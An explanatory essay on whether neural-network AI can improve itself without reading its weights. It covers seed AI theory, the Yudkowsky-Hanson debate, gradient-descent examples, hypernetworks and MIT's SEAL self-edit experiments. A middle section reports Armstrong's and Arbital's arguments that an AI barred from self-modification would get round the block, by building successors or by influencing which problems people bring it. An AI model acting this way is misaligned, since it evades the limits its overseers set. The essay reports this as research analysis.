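# Can an AI improve itself by writing its own training data, without understanding its weights?

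## Why would unreadable weights stop an AI from rewriting itself?

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an AI system could make itself more capable, then use the added capability to improve itself again. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) describes such a system as one that gets better at getting better. For most of its history, the idea was a matter for theorists. In the summer of 2026, Der Spiegel (2026) reported that few ideas excited AI experts as much. It quoted Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which had written that such systems did not yet exist but "could arrive before most institutions are prepared."

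The best-known accounts of the idea describe a program that reads its own code, understands it and writes a better version. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, whose abilities depend on billions of weights, numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Whether this rules out self-improvement altogether or only one form of it depends on why the program needed to read its code.

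### Machines that design better machines

Self-improvement was on the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, and Alan Turing proposed a "child machine" that people could teach until it reached adult intelligence (Hall, 2007, *Self-improving AI*). Hall writes that attempts to build a system that improves itself indefinitely had failed for half a century, and that sceptics called the hope of building one the bootstrap fallacy.

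The classic argument for self-improving AI comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician Irving John Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

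This argument requires only that the machine be good at design, however it works inside. Good had sketched the argument earlier in a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, which was about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good (1962) later thought that programming alone might not be enough, and that builders might have to put random-looking, brain-like networks into the machine.

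A later version of the story added the requirement that the machine understand itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, coined the term seed AI. *Seed AI*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, defines it as a general AI that improves itself by recursively rewriting its own source code (the program text that programmers write) without human intervention. It might start with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level over many rounds. The researcher Steve Omohundro, on the site Self-Aware Systems (2007), described how much self-knowledge this takes. His self-improving system has a model of its own program, the language the program is written in, the hardware it runs on and the logic it reasons with, and it can reason about changing any of them.

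Yudkowsky described the mechanism at length in a late 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Suppose someone gives a capable AI an ordinary programming task, to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI's own memory runs on X. If the AI finds a better algorithm, X+1, it can put X+1 into its own code. It then has a better memory for every later problem, including how to improve itself further.

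What makes this different from ordinary progress, on Yudkowsky's account, is that the output of the process becomes its input. He compares a bond whose owner spends the interest with a bond whose owner buys more bonds with it. In the former case the total return after time *t* is

y = m · t

where *m* is the yearly payment. In the latter case growth depends on what has already accumulated:

dy/dt = m · y, which gives y = e^(m·t)

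The straight line has become an exponential curve. Yudkowsky does not think solving equations like these can describe a self-improving AI. They only show why past trends might be a poor guide once an AI starts improving itself.

The loop can also die out. An optimising compiler, a program that translates source code into faster machine code, can process its own source code, gain one boost of perhaps 50 percent, and then never improve again. EURISKO, an early program that modified its own rules of thumb, made a few useful modifications and then stalled. Yudkowsky thought both were too weak to keep going. He expected that people would have to improve an AI until its own improvements were large enough to set off further ones, and that it would then become far more capable than anything else around within weeks or hours. Growth slow enough for people to follow would, in his view, need an unlikely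 law of diminishing returns.

Hanson did not believe in the sudden jump, and he compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of cities to produce one city vastly better than all others, because a city works well mostly by getting lots of details right. The parts of a mind also depend intricately on each other, and nobody ever knows enough to manage a vast redesign. This complexity would be a problem even if the mind's code were perfectly readable, since someone can understand every line of a program and still misjudge how the whole will respond to a change.

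Another passage in the debate matters more for neural networks. In it, Yudkowsky explained why humans, who have been improving their tools and methods for thousands of years, have not already gone through an explosion of this kind. His answer was that people cannot see the algorithms their brains run on. You do not know how your hippocampus stores memories, how it might store them better, or what a slight degradation would do to you. Science changed what people knew and how they learned it, but did not change their neural circuitry. An AI would be different because it could look at its own circuitry and rewrite it. So from the beginning, the classical argument used opacity to explain why humans could not rewrite themselves as an AI would.

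*Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022) gives a historical reason for assuming that an AI could inspect and understand its own design. In 2003 deep learning (the training of large neural networks) did not work, and nothing else worked very well, so it was reasonable to guess that people would have to understand intelligence to build it. An AI built from that understanding would come with an explanation of its own design. *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* (2021) likewise interprets the 2008 essay as describing self-improvement by explicit thought, in which the AI reads research papers and discusses ideas, and notes that Yudkowsky had not foreseen that neural networks would become the dominant approach.

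### What the weights are and where they come from

A neural network is, in effect, a very large formula. A language model, for example, turns text into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the results and puts the sums through a simple function. It repeats this through many layers, then produces a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The program that does this arithmetic is short, and a competent programmer can read it. With random weights the same program produces gibberish, so nearly everything that distinguishes a capable model from a useless one is in the weights.

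Nobody chooses them by hand. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them by a procedure called gradient descent. Take a toy network with a single weight *w*, which multiplies its input by *w*. The weight is 2, the input is 3 and the right answer is 9. The network outputs 6, and the squared error is 3² = 9. Calculus gives the slope of the error, that is, how fast the error changes as *w* changes: here it is −18, so a larger *w* would mean a smaller error. Gradient descent then applies the rule

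new weight = old weight − step size × slope

With a step size of 0.01, the weight moves from 2 to 2.18, the output from 6 to 6.54, and the squared error from 9 to about 6.05. Many more steps bring *w* close to 3. In a real model, the training program uses the same calculation to find a slope for each of billions of weights at once, and repeats the step over enormous quantities of text, without anyone deciding what a particular weight is for.

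Developers fine-tune a trained model by repeating this process with a smaller set of data, such as several thousand questions with good answers. The procedure starts from the model's existing weights instead of random ones and produces a changed model.

Weight legibility is the degree to which a person or the model itself can tell from the weights what they do and what changing them would do. It is currently low but not zero, since interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, have traced some of the structure in them. *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026), a post on the blog New Savanna, quotes a conversation in which a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, describes the difficulty: "The weights are not readable the way code is readable." Code has variable names, control flow and signs of what the design was meant to do, while a language model looking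 at its weights would find hundreds of billions of numbers with no such labels. Nothing indicates that the chatbot had inspected its own weights, so it has no special authority here, but its description matches what human critics of the seed AI story have written.

The same reply includes a stronger claim, based on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that no system can ever view itself fully from outside. The objection does not depend on this claim. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements. That does not prevent a program from reading and improving its own code, and compilers routinely translate their own source code. The trouble with weights comes from how people now build networks, not from a theorem about self-reference.

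### The objection, step by step

With these pieces in place, the opacity objection runs as follows.

1. To improve itself in the way the seed AI story describes, a system must be able to tell what its parts do and what changing them would do.
2. In a neural network, the parts that matter for its abilities are mostly its weights, and not the short program that runs them.
3. Nobody, the network included, can read from the weights what they do or what changing them would do, except in fragments.
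4. A network clever enough to overcome this would already be so capable that reading its own weights could not explain how it got there.
5. Therefore a neural network will not reach great capability by improving itself in the way the seed AI story describes.

Premise 2 rests on the distinction between code and data, which are separate in a conventional program. The search routine of a library catalogue may take up a few hundred lines, and a programmer can improve it without looking at any of the million book records it searches. The seed AI story relies on this separation, because the AI has to reason only about its compact code. A trained network has no such division. Training packs whatever procedure the network uses to add two numbers into the same arrays of weights as whatever lets it name the capital of France. Nobody can extract the procedure, improve it and put it back without dealing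 with everything else stored there.

Premise 3 also rests on how networks are made. A programmer who expects to revise a program divides it into modules so that changing one part does not break another. Gradient descent only reduces error, so a trained network need not be modular. Advocates of seed AI thought that systems not designed for self-improvement, including neural networks, would have a harder time improving themselves.

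Premise 4 has the weakest support. It is a guess about the order in which AI systems will gain abilities, and people who make it tend to admit that it rests on intuition. A critic might object that AI systems will learn to predict the effects of edits to weights, much as they learned to predict how proteins fold, well before they can do everything else.

People who raise this objection often still expect feedback loops in AI development, with AI systems writing software, searching for better network designs and helping to train their successors. But they deny that a network can do to its own weights what Yudkowsky's imagined program does to algorithm X. This matters to them mainly because the seed AI story comes with a forecast of a leap in capability within weeks. If self-rewriting was the main reason to expect that leap, and networks cannot rewrite themselves, the expectation should weaken.

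The argument here depends on premise 1, that improvement requires understanding. In the seed AI story, understanding serves several purposes, and the strength of the objection differs for each.

### What reading the code was supposed to provide

A program that can read its source code can find the lines that handle memory, replace them and run the new version. A network's weights are numbers in a file, and any program with access to the file can overwrite them, but it is hard to know which numbers to write. The instruction "become better at algebra" does not identify which weights to change, and numbers picked at random would almost certainly make the network worse.

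Reading its own code was also supposed to let an AI know in advance that a change would be an improvement. Suppose a programmer replaces a search through every record of a sorted list with one that halves the list at each step. The programmer can work out on paper that searching a million records will take at most about 20 comparisons instead of up to a million. Yudkowsky contrasts this insight with natural selection, which only tries small changes to the current design and keeps what works. When a critic predicted in 2008 that self-surgery would kill many AIs, he answered that an AI with insight into its own algorithms would not proceed by random testing, because it would know which tasks its memory code serves and so what counts as better memory. He also granted that an AI without such insight would have more difficulty rewriting itself, and that human programmers would probably dominate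 its development in the meantime. The strictest version of the requirement is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

An AI rewriting itself would also need assurance that its goals will be preserved. A more capable successor with different goals would not be an improvement from the point of view of the original AI or the people who built it. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes the outcome he hopes for as an AI that never makes a change that might alter its values, under a guarantee strong enough to hold through a billion modifications in a row. If each change carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of corrupting the goals, a billion changes would cause about a thousand corruptions on average, and the chance of avoiding all of them would be practically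 zero. He wants the guarantee to cover the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions, not the external consequences, which presupposes that someone can locate that criterion inside the system. In a neural network, a proof that a change to the weights preserves such a property would probably have to be about as complicated as the weights themselves.

Editing code would also make gains quick, inexpensive and repeatable. Changing a line costs almost nothing, and the improved program can start on the next edit immediately. Forecasts that self-improvement would take only weeks or hours depend on this. Retraining a large network from scratch takes months and a great deal of money. But speed and low cost are not enough, since each gain must also make further gains possible. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each neutron releases an average of 0.9994 further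 neutrons but grows if each releases 1.0006, though the underlying process is the same.

A system can have some of these four things without the others, as the cases in the 2008 debate show. An optimising compiler has a means of change, and there are good grounds to expect a faster program and strong assurance that the program will still do the same job, but the improvement stops after one round. EURISKO could alter its own rules, but its gains also stopped. Natural selection has a means of change, in mutation and inheritance, but no foresight and no fixed goal. Its gains did build on one another, over hundreds of millions of years, and led to the human brain.

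## How can a model change weights it cannot read?

A language model can change its weights without reading them by writing text that a training program uses to adjust the weights. Developers routinely fine-tune models with such programs, usually on text that people wrote or chose. In self-training, the model writes some or all of the text.

### From a sentence to new weights

Suppose a model writes the training sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra." The training program runs the model over the sentence and, at each position, compares the predicted probabilities with the word that actually follows. The result is a number called the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word. If the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.1, the loss at that position is −log 0.1, or about 2.3. With a probability of 0.9 the loss would be about 0.1.

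The program then uses backpropagation to compute a slope for each weight, which is how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. A network is a long chain of simple operations, and the chain rule of calculus gives the slope of the whole chain by multiplying the slopes of the individual operations. Backpropagation starts at the loss and works back through the layers, reusing the results from each layer for the one before it. Computing the slopes for all the weights this way takes only a few times as much computation as running the model once. Changing the weights one at a time and measuring the loss each time would take billions of runs.

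Finally, an optimiser changes all the weights together. In its simplest form it applies the rule

θ' = θ − η∇L(θ; D)

θ stands for all the weights before the update and θ' for the weights after it. D is the data, L(θ; D) is the loss on that data, and ∇L, the gradient, is the list of slopes, one for each weight. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The same rule moved a single weight from 2 to 2.18 in the earlier example. Widely used optimisers such as Adam also rescale each slope using averages of past slopes, but they too follow a fixed rule.

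A model that trains itself controls only some of these terms. It can write D. If the developers allow it, it can also choose η or the number of passes over the data, as the model does in SEAL, a 2025 system for self-written fine-tuning data. And it can supply a reward r for each piece of text, which multiplies that text's loss:

L(θ; D) = Σ rᵢ · (−log p(yᵢ))

where yᵢ is the *i*-th piece of text and p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gives to it. A text with a reward of 2 pulls on the weights twice as hard as a text with a reward of 1. A reward of 0 cancels the text's effect, and a negative reward makes the text less likely in future.

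Training computes the gradient ∇L and the new weights θ' from the current weights and the data, so the model does not write either one. The new weights may not be better. Training on text full of mistakes teaches the model those mistakes, and training on samples from its own predictions teaches it nothing on average unless something selects among the samples.

### An example with two weights

Take a toy model that answers one question with either A or B. It has two weights, *u* and *v*, and multiplies them to get a score called a logit, z = u·v. It converts the logit into a probability with the formula

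p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

At the start u = 2 and v = 0, so z = 0 and p(A) = 0.5. The model is undecided.

Now the model writes "A" as its training target. The loss is −log p(A), and η is 0.5. For this loss, the slope with respect to the logit is p(A) − 1, which is −0.5. The chain rule passes it back to the two weights:

slope for u = −0.5 × v = 0

slope for v = −0.5 × u = −1

The optimiser therefore leaves *u* at 2 and moves *v* from 0 to 0.5. This raises the logit to 1 and p(A) to 0.73. If the program repeats the step with the same target, *u* rises to about 2.07, *v* to about 0.77 and p(A) to 0.83.

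The model set only the target, and the algorithm calculated how to change the weights from the slopes. The model therefore did not need the information that it had two weights, that its answer depended on their product, or that *v* had to move first.

The algorithm does not check whether A is the right answer. If the model had written "B", the same procedure would have moved *v* to −0.5 and lowered p(A) to 0.27. With a learning rate of 5 instead of 0.5, a single one-letter example would have pushed p(A) above 0.9999.

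### Using every weight is not understanding them

Backpropagation uses the value of every weight, but it produces only a slope for each one. The slope gives the effect of a very small change in that weight on the loss for the data in D. It is not enough to determine what the weight is for, what a large change would do, or how the model will behave on questions outside D.

The toy model shows how little that can be. In the first step the slope for *u* was 0, which might suggest that *u* did not matter. In fact, changing *v* only had an effect because *u* was 2. If both weights had started at 0, both slopes would have been 0, and the model would have stayed undecided for ever, however many times it wrote "A". Anyone who can read the formula z = u·v sees immediately that raising both weights together would solve the problem. (Developers of real networks avoid this particular trap by starting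 from random weights.)

Side effects are harder to avoid. Suppose the toy model also answers a second question, with the logit −2·*v*. Before the update, it gives A a probability of 0.5 on this question too. Afterwards *v* is 0.5, so the second logit is −1 and the probability has fallen to 0.27. The data contained nothing about the second question, so the gradient did not account for it. Someone who understood both formulas could have set *u* to 20 and *v* to 0.05, which gives the same 0.73 on the first question and only lowers the second from 0.5 to about 0.48. Gradient descent would move the weights toward such a compromise only if D included the second question.

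So the update procedure lets a model change its weights and predict a little about the result, since a small enough step will normally reduce the loss on the data at hand. A reasoner that understood the weights could predict much more.

Similarly, a student who writes flashcards and learns from them changes the connections in her brain without knowing which ones. *vSFT* (2026), a paper on updating the weights of AI agents from spoken or written feedback, likens the changes in neural connections behind human learning to weight updates. Yudkowsky used the opacity of the brain to explain why human self-improvement had never exploded, even though people could always study. So a model's ability to improve itself without understanding its weights is no reason by itself to expect an explosion. However, a model can do some things a student cannot, such as saving a copy of itself before each lesson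 and going back to it if the lesson does harm.

### Are weights like compiled code?

One reply to the opacity objection is that a model's weights are like a compiled binary, and its training data is like the source code. Hardly anyone could follow the machine instructions in a binary, but programmers can still improve the software by editing the source and compiling it again.

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, applied this comparison to neural networks in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. He wrote that a network's source code consists mostly of the dataset, which defines the desired behaviour, and the architecture, a rough skeleton whose details training fills in. Training compiles the dataset into the binary, which is the finished network. People do not write the binary themselves because typical networks have millions of weights and coding directly in them is hard (Karpathy, cited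 in Boykis, 2017, *Data ex machina*).

*Is recursive self-improvement possible?*, a page on AISafety.info, uses the same idea to defend the possibility of self-improvement. According to the page, an AI could improve the code that defines its architecture or collects its training data, without having to change each weight directly. An AI could also improve the training program and the software that controls which instructions and tools the finished network gets. Most of this code is short enough for a capable language model to read.

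The comparison is a fairly good answer to the part of the objection about how a model could change its weights. Someone can work on an ability without working directly on the weights that store it. Human developers have made each generation of language models more capable than the last without being able to read the models' weights.

A programmer can often work out from source code what the binary will do, because a compiler has to preserve the code's meaning. A dataset determines much less about how the trained model will behave. Many different networks can fit the same examples but respond differently to other inputs, and two training runs that start from different random weights may produce models that behave differently on unusual questions. A model could therefore read every line of its training data and still have to test the result.

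Training a large network is also much more expensive than compiling a program. *Is recursive self-improvement possible?* describes some critics who think that the complexity and computing costs of deep learning may make self-improvement infeasible or not worth the money. Fine-tuning avoids much of the cost by modifying existing weights, whereas an ordinary compiler does not take an old binary and a page of new source and return a modified binary. The drawback is that the weights come to depend on a whole series of updates and their order.

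The writer Ted Chiang, whom *Is recursive self-improvement possible?* lists among the sceptics, also compares AIs to compilers. He argues that both can improve themselves, but only up to a point. Another sceptical argument is that ability grows slowly with computing power, so better training code will not improve it much. But a child learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the text that a large language model needs, which is a reason to doubt that the limit on self-improvement is low. Some learning method therefore needs much less data, though this does not show that AI systems will find it.

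### Self-improvement without self-modification

In a 2015 post called "Self-improvement without self-modification", AI risk researcher Stuart Armstrong argued more generally that an AI that cannot modify its own program can build another agent and transfer its resources and abilities to that agent. Or it can stay as it is and change the process around it. By paying more attention to the problems people bring it, it can influence which ones they bring. If it cannot run experiments on people, it can give advice that leads to more natural experiments. In the comments, Armstrong compared self-modification to training to run to work faster, and the alternative to working from home.

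Armstrong wanted to show, as a point about safety, that locking an AI out of its own code would not stop it from improving. Arbital's *Averting the convergent instrumental strategy of self-improvement* goes further, predicting that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with broad abilities like those of people, would by default look for ways around a naive block on self-improvement. It would do so because greater ability is useful for so many goals.

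The argument also works against the opacity objection, because an AI that cannot read its weights is in much the same position as an AI that may not change them. To build a strong successor, an AI needs to know how to train networks, not what any particular weight does. Human researchers have this knowledge and publish it in papers that language models are trained on. Not knowing how it works therefore need not prevent an AI from building something better.

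For a self-training model, modifying itself and building a successor differ mostly in whether the developers keep the old weights. A fine-tuning run reads one file of weights and writes another. The training is identical either way, but people will tend to say that the model changed if the developers delete the old file, and that it produced a new version if they keep both. Armstrong's examples still leave the AI needing to make sure that the new agent pursues the same goals, a problem that editing its own code was supposed to solve.

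### Could a model edit its weights directly?

Some people think weights are only temporarily opaque, and that AI systems will learn to predict the effects of editing them, as they learned to predict how proteins fold. A model with this skill could give itself a new reasoning ability by editing its weights directly.

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*, a 2023 forum post, goes further and describes an AGI that works out which algorithms its network has learned, writes them as ordinary code, and replaces parts of the network with them. It could then improve the code by reasoning about it, as in the seed AI story, without an expensive supercomputer. The post lists the assumptions behind this scenario and says the shakiest may be that the extracted algorithms would run efficiently on available hardware. It is also unclear which skills have compact algorithms. A few lines of code can add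 numbers better than any network, but nobody has found anything similar for writing a poem or recognising a face.

The usual objection to editing weights directly is that fine-tuning takes less work. Choosing a helpful edit requires knowing how the model's errors depend on its weights, which backpropagation already computes. A network that predicted the right edit without running backpropagation would need to have learned some equivalent calculation, and it would still need feedback on whether its edits worked. If a model is bad at arithmetic, fine-tuning it to use a calculator is probably easier than designing an adding circuit for its weights.

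I would expect direct editing to be most useful where fine-tuning is weakest... 

that is, in changing one ability and leaving the others alone, as with the choice of 20 and 0.05 for the toy model's weights. Interpretability tools that forecast the effects of training are a step in that direction, but they are still far from the kind of understanding that a programmer has of code.

### Networks that write weights

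A third kind of system uses a hypernetwork, which *MoEGen* (2026) defines as a network that generates weights for another network. The system doesn't run gradient descent or read the old weights when it writes the new ones. *MoEGen* traces hypernetworks to 2016.

Generating billions of weights would be impractical, so recent hypernetworks generate a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Where the model multiplies its input *x* by a large table of weights W, the add-on contributes a second term:

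output = Wx + BAx

*A* and *B* are thin tables of numbers. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA of rank 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, built a hypernetwork that produces a LoRA in one pass from a plain-English task description and labels for the layer and part of the model. It does not take the model's weights as input. The team trained it on 479 tasks and tested it on ten benchmarks it had not trained on, covering reasoning, science, mathematics and coding. The unmodified model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, averaged 55.8 percent, compared with 67.7 percent when using LoRAs from the best hypernetwork. Most of that gain did not depend on the task description, since a single ordinary LoRA trained on all the training tasks together reached 66.3 percent.

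Wrong descriptions did lower scores. On nine tasks the hypernetwork had learned, average scores were above 72 percent with matching descriptions and 51.4 percent with descriptions from other tasks, which is worse than with no add-on.

Charakorn and colleagues also compared two ways of training the hypernetwork. The first trained it to copy the numbers in existing LoRAs, and the second trained it to produce LoRAs that made the model answer correctly. On new tasks, the first method averaged 61.8 percent and the second 66.3 percent. The team's explanation is that LoRAs for similar tasks do not have similar weights. Two sets of numbers can look unrelated and do nearly the same job, so it is hard to tell what a LoRA does by reading its weights, but a network can still learn to write them.

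The later *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the task description with a document. The target model reads the document, and the hypernetwork turns the resulting activations (the numbers that pass between the model's layers) into a LoRA. The model can then answer questions about the document without seeing it again. The activations depend on the weights, so this hypernetwork gets some indirect information about them. The comparison below uses 100 reading passages, and a score of 1 means doing as well as the original model with the passage in view.

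| How the passage gets into the weights | Score | Time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient training on the actual test question | 0.988 | 8.8 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 0.866 | 0.09 seconds |
| Gradient training on 100 generated questions | 0.650 | 631 seconds |
| Gradient training on 20 generated questions | 0.506 | 129 seconds |

The top row is an upper bound, since nobody knows the test question in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect that gradient training with hundreds or thousands of generated questions would outperform their system but take even longer. For quick updates, though, the claim that fine-tuning takes fewer resources than other ways of changing weights no longer holds.

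The process still depends on gradient descent, which trained the hypernetwork beforehand on millions of passages. *Parametric Skills* (2026) also uses gradients to train its hypernetwork, which turns written instructions for a skill into a LoRA, and keeps the underlying model frozen during that training. *vSFT* comes closest to a loop, because its hypernetwork updates an agent's weights repeatedly as a supervisor comments on the agent's work. The agent could in principle write those comments itself, but the loop still would not be recursive unless something also improved the hypernetwork.

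### Does a system need a complete view of itself?

Even if no system could ever see itself completely, that would not rule out self-improvement, because a system can improve without a complete view. The toy model, for example, moved towards a target without any view of its two weights. A critic might object that the training program changed the weights and is not part of the model. In that case the model had help, but it still improved without a complete view. If the program does count as part of the system, then one part of the system uses every weight, but no part understands them all.

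An AI could also improve only part of itself. *Is recursive self-improvement possible?* gives partial self-modification as one of Armstrong's reasons for thinking that an AI would not need access to its whole codebase. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes about 30 sublevels on which an AI might improve, from its hardware to its learning to its master algorithm, and suggests that the returns on each diminish but could multiply together. As an illustration, 30 improvements of 10 percent each would multiply to a factor of about 17, but real improvements may well overlap or interfere with each other.

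A system that needs certainty would still benefit from a complete view. The toy model could not have predicted from its training target that its answer to the second question would change. It would have found the change only if it had tested itself on that question again after the update.

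## What happens when a model writes its own fine-tuning data?

In June 2025, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs), in which a language model writes the text for its own next round of fine-tuning. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call this text a self-edit and compare the model to a student preparing for an exam. Many students rewrite their lecture notes in their own words because they understand and remember them better that way. The team wanted to know whether a model also learns more from its own notes than from the original text, and whether training could make it better at writing them.

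Models had produced their own training data before. In STaR, a 2022 method by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, a model writes out its reasoning on problems whose answers people already know. A program throws away the reasoning that led to wrong answers and fine-tunes the model on the rest, and then the model tries again. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), which uses a cycle of the same kind, writes the filter as

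D = {(x, y) : R(x, y) = 1}

where *x* is a problem, *y* is the model's solution and R is a check that returns 1 if the solution passes. Self-Instruct, also from 2022, applied self-written data to following instructions. Its developers gave a model a small set of tasks that people had written, and the model wrote many more, with responses. After some filtering, the developers fine-tuned the model on the result.

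Both methods decide whether a text is good before training on it, so they can misjudge how much it will teach the model. A correct solution teaches little if the model already gets that kind of problem right every time, and a clumsy list of facts may teach a lot. In SEAL, a program instead trains a copy of the model on the text, tests the copy, and uses the score to rate the text.

### An inner loop and an outer loop

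Each task in SEAL has a context C, such as an encyclopedia passage, and a test τ, such as questions about the passage with their answers. The model reads C and writes a self-edit SE. The inner loop is an ordinary fine-tuning step:

θ' = SFT(θ, SE)

To save time, the program applies supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only to a LoRA add-on. The updated model then takes the test. In the experiments with passages, it no longer has access to the passage.

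The outer loop uses the test scores to make the model better at writing self-edits. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards outputs for their results. Suppose a passage comes with five questions. The model writes five self-edits, the program trains a separate copy of the model on each, and the copies answer 1, 2, 2, 4 and 3 questions correctly. The fourth self-edit gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The program then discards the copies and fine-tunes the original weights with the reward-weighted loss, treating the self-edits as responses to C. Since the rewards are only 0 or 1, this is the same as fine-tuning on the self-edits that earned a 1. The team also tried two more elaborate reinforcement-learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, but found the training unstable.

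The outer loop is meant to teach the model how to write notes, rather than the contents of any one passage. After this training, the model can read a new passage, write a self-edit and learn from it using only the inner loop.

### The model does not see its weights

How useful a self-edit is depends on the weights of the model that trains on it. A sentence stating that Canberra is the capital of Australia helps only a model that doesn't already know it. In reinforcement learning terms, the state (everything that determines the reward) is therefore the pair (C, θ). But the model observes only C because, as Zweiger and colleagues write, "placing θ directly in context is infeasible".

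The larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, has about 7 billion weights but can take in at most about 130,000 tokens (words or word fragments) at once. Even at one token per weight, the weights would be more than 50,000 times too long to fit. A longer context would not help much as long as nobody can tell from the weights what the model has learned.

SEAL works around this by trying several self-edits and measuring the results, rather than predicting which one will suit the current weights. A self-edit that helped earlier weights may not help the current ones, so in each round the team had the current model write new self-edits and tested them on that same model.

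The outer loop also ignores how the reward changes with θ, which it could in principle use. The reward has no usable gradient, so the program treats it as a fixed number. The only information about the weights that reaches the model is which of its self-edits earned a reward. "As humans, we know how we learn best," Jyothish Pari, one of the lead researchers, told MIT News in *Teaching large language models to absorb new knowledge*, adding that the team wanted to give language models the same ability. If SEAL does give a model this ability, it comes from hundreds of fine-tuning runs rather than from the model inspecting its own weights.

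### Learning facts from a passage

For the knowledge experiment, the team took passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia passages with human-written questions about them. Qwen2.5-7B can understand these passages when they are in its prompt, but cannot reliably answer the questions without them. The team prompted the model to read a passage and list implications "derived directly or indirectly from the content". Some were inferences and others restated the passage. The program turned each line into a separate training document.

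In each round of the outer loop, the model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The program trained the model on each self-edit and tested the result, and repeated this three times with different random seeds to average out luck. That made 750 fine-tuning runs, which took about six hours on two high-end graphics processors. The program kept only the best self-edit for each passage, so the model had just 50 examples per round from which to learn to write better ones.

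After two rounds, the team tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. GPT-4.1, a larger model from OpenAI, graded the answers against reference answers. In one version of the test, the model learned one passage at a time. In the other, it learned all 200 in one training run, with five self-edits per passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
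|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and its own implications, without the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL, after two rounds of the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, although the passage contained the answers. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later study of the same problem, explains that a model fine-tuned on so little text often fits the particular wording and fails when a question puts the fact differently. Several restatements of a fact make this less likely. Implications the model wrote itself raised the score by about 6 points over the passage alone, and the outer loop added another 7.

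In the single-passage test, SEAL's data beat GPT-4.1's by 0.7 points, or about seven questions out of 974, which is too small a lead to mean much. Matching a much larger model is still a good result for a model with 7 billion weights. SEAL scored lower with 200 passages than with one, which the team thinks is probably because the updates for different passages interfered with each other. But it kept its lead, even though the outer loop had only rewarded self-edits for one passage at a time.

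In the right-hand column, even the implications Qwen wrote before the outer loop beat GPT-4.1's. This might suggest that a model can write better training data for itself than another model can, perhaps through some inside knowledge of its own weights. But in the single-passage test, GPT-4.1's data, written from the passage alone, did far better than Qwen's did before the outer loop. The order with 200 passages may not hold either. The team later revised the paper, and a summary on a company website, SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), gives 58.2 percent for SEAL and 59.4 percent for GPT-4.1's data. Tang and colleagues also report 58.2 percent with SEAL's setting of five samples per passage, but the GPT-4.1 figure comes only from the summary.

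### A better prompt did as much as the outer loop

The self-edits got longer and more detailed as training went on. Zweiger and colleagues therefore checked whether they could get the same gain just by asking for more text, and also tried asking for rewritten passages or for questions and answers. These are the single-passage scores:

| What the prompt asked for | No outer loop | One round | Two rounds |
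|---|---|---|---|
| Implications | 39.7 | 43.7 | 47.0 |
| A long list of implications | 49.3 | 52.4 | 51.8 |
| A very long list of implications | 45.0 | 51.5 | 52.1 |
| The passage rewritten in a few different ways | 49.4 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| Questions and answers | 37.3 | 42.8 | 48.7 |

Without any reinforcement learning, adding the word "long" to the prompt or asking for rewrites raised the score more than two rounds of the outer loop with the original prompt. The people who reworded the prompt could not understand the weights either, so they also found these improvements by trial and error, but with much less computation.

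The outer loop still helped with every prompt. The team reports gains of roughly 6 to 11 points, though the table shows only 2.5 for the prompt that asks for a long list of implications. Most of the improvement came early. In the second round, three of the five prompts gained less than a point or lost a little. The team found diminishing returns after two rounds with the original prompt, and suggests that the model had settled on a style that breaks a passage into simple facts. That style may be close to the best this prompt allows.

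### Letting the model choose the training settings

The second experiment used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Fine-tuning a small model on the example pairs can help it solve the puzzle, especially if a program creates extra examples by rotating, flipping or resizing the grids.

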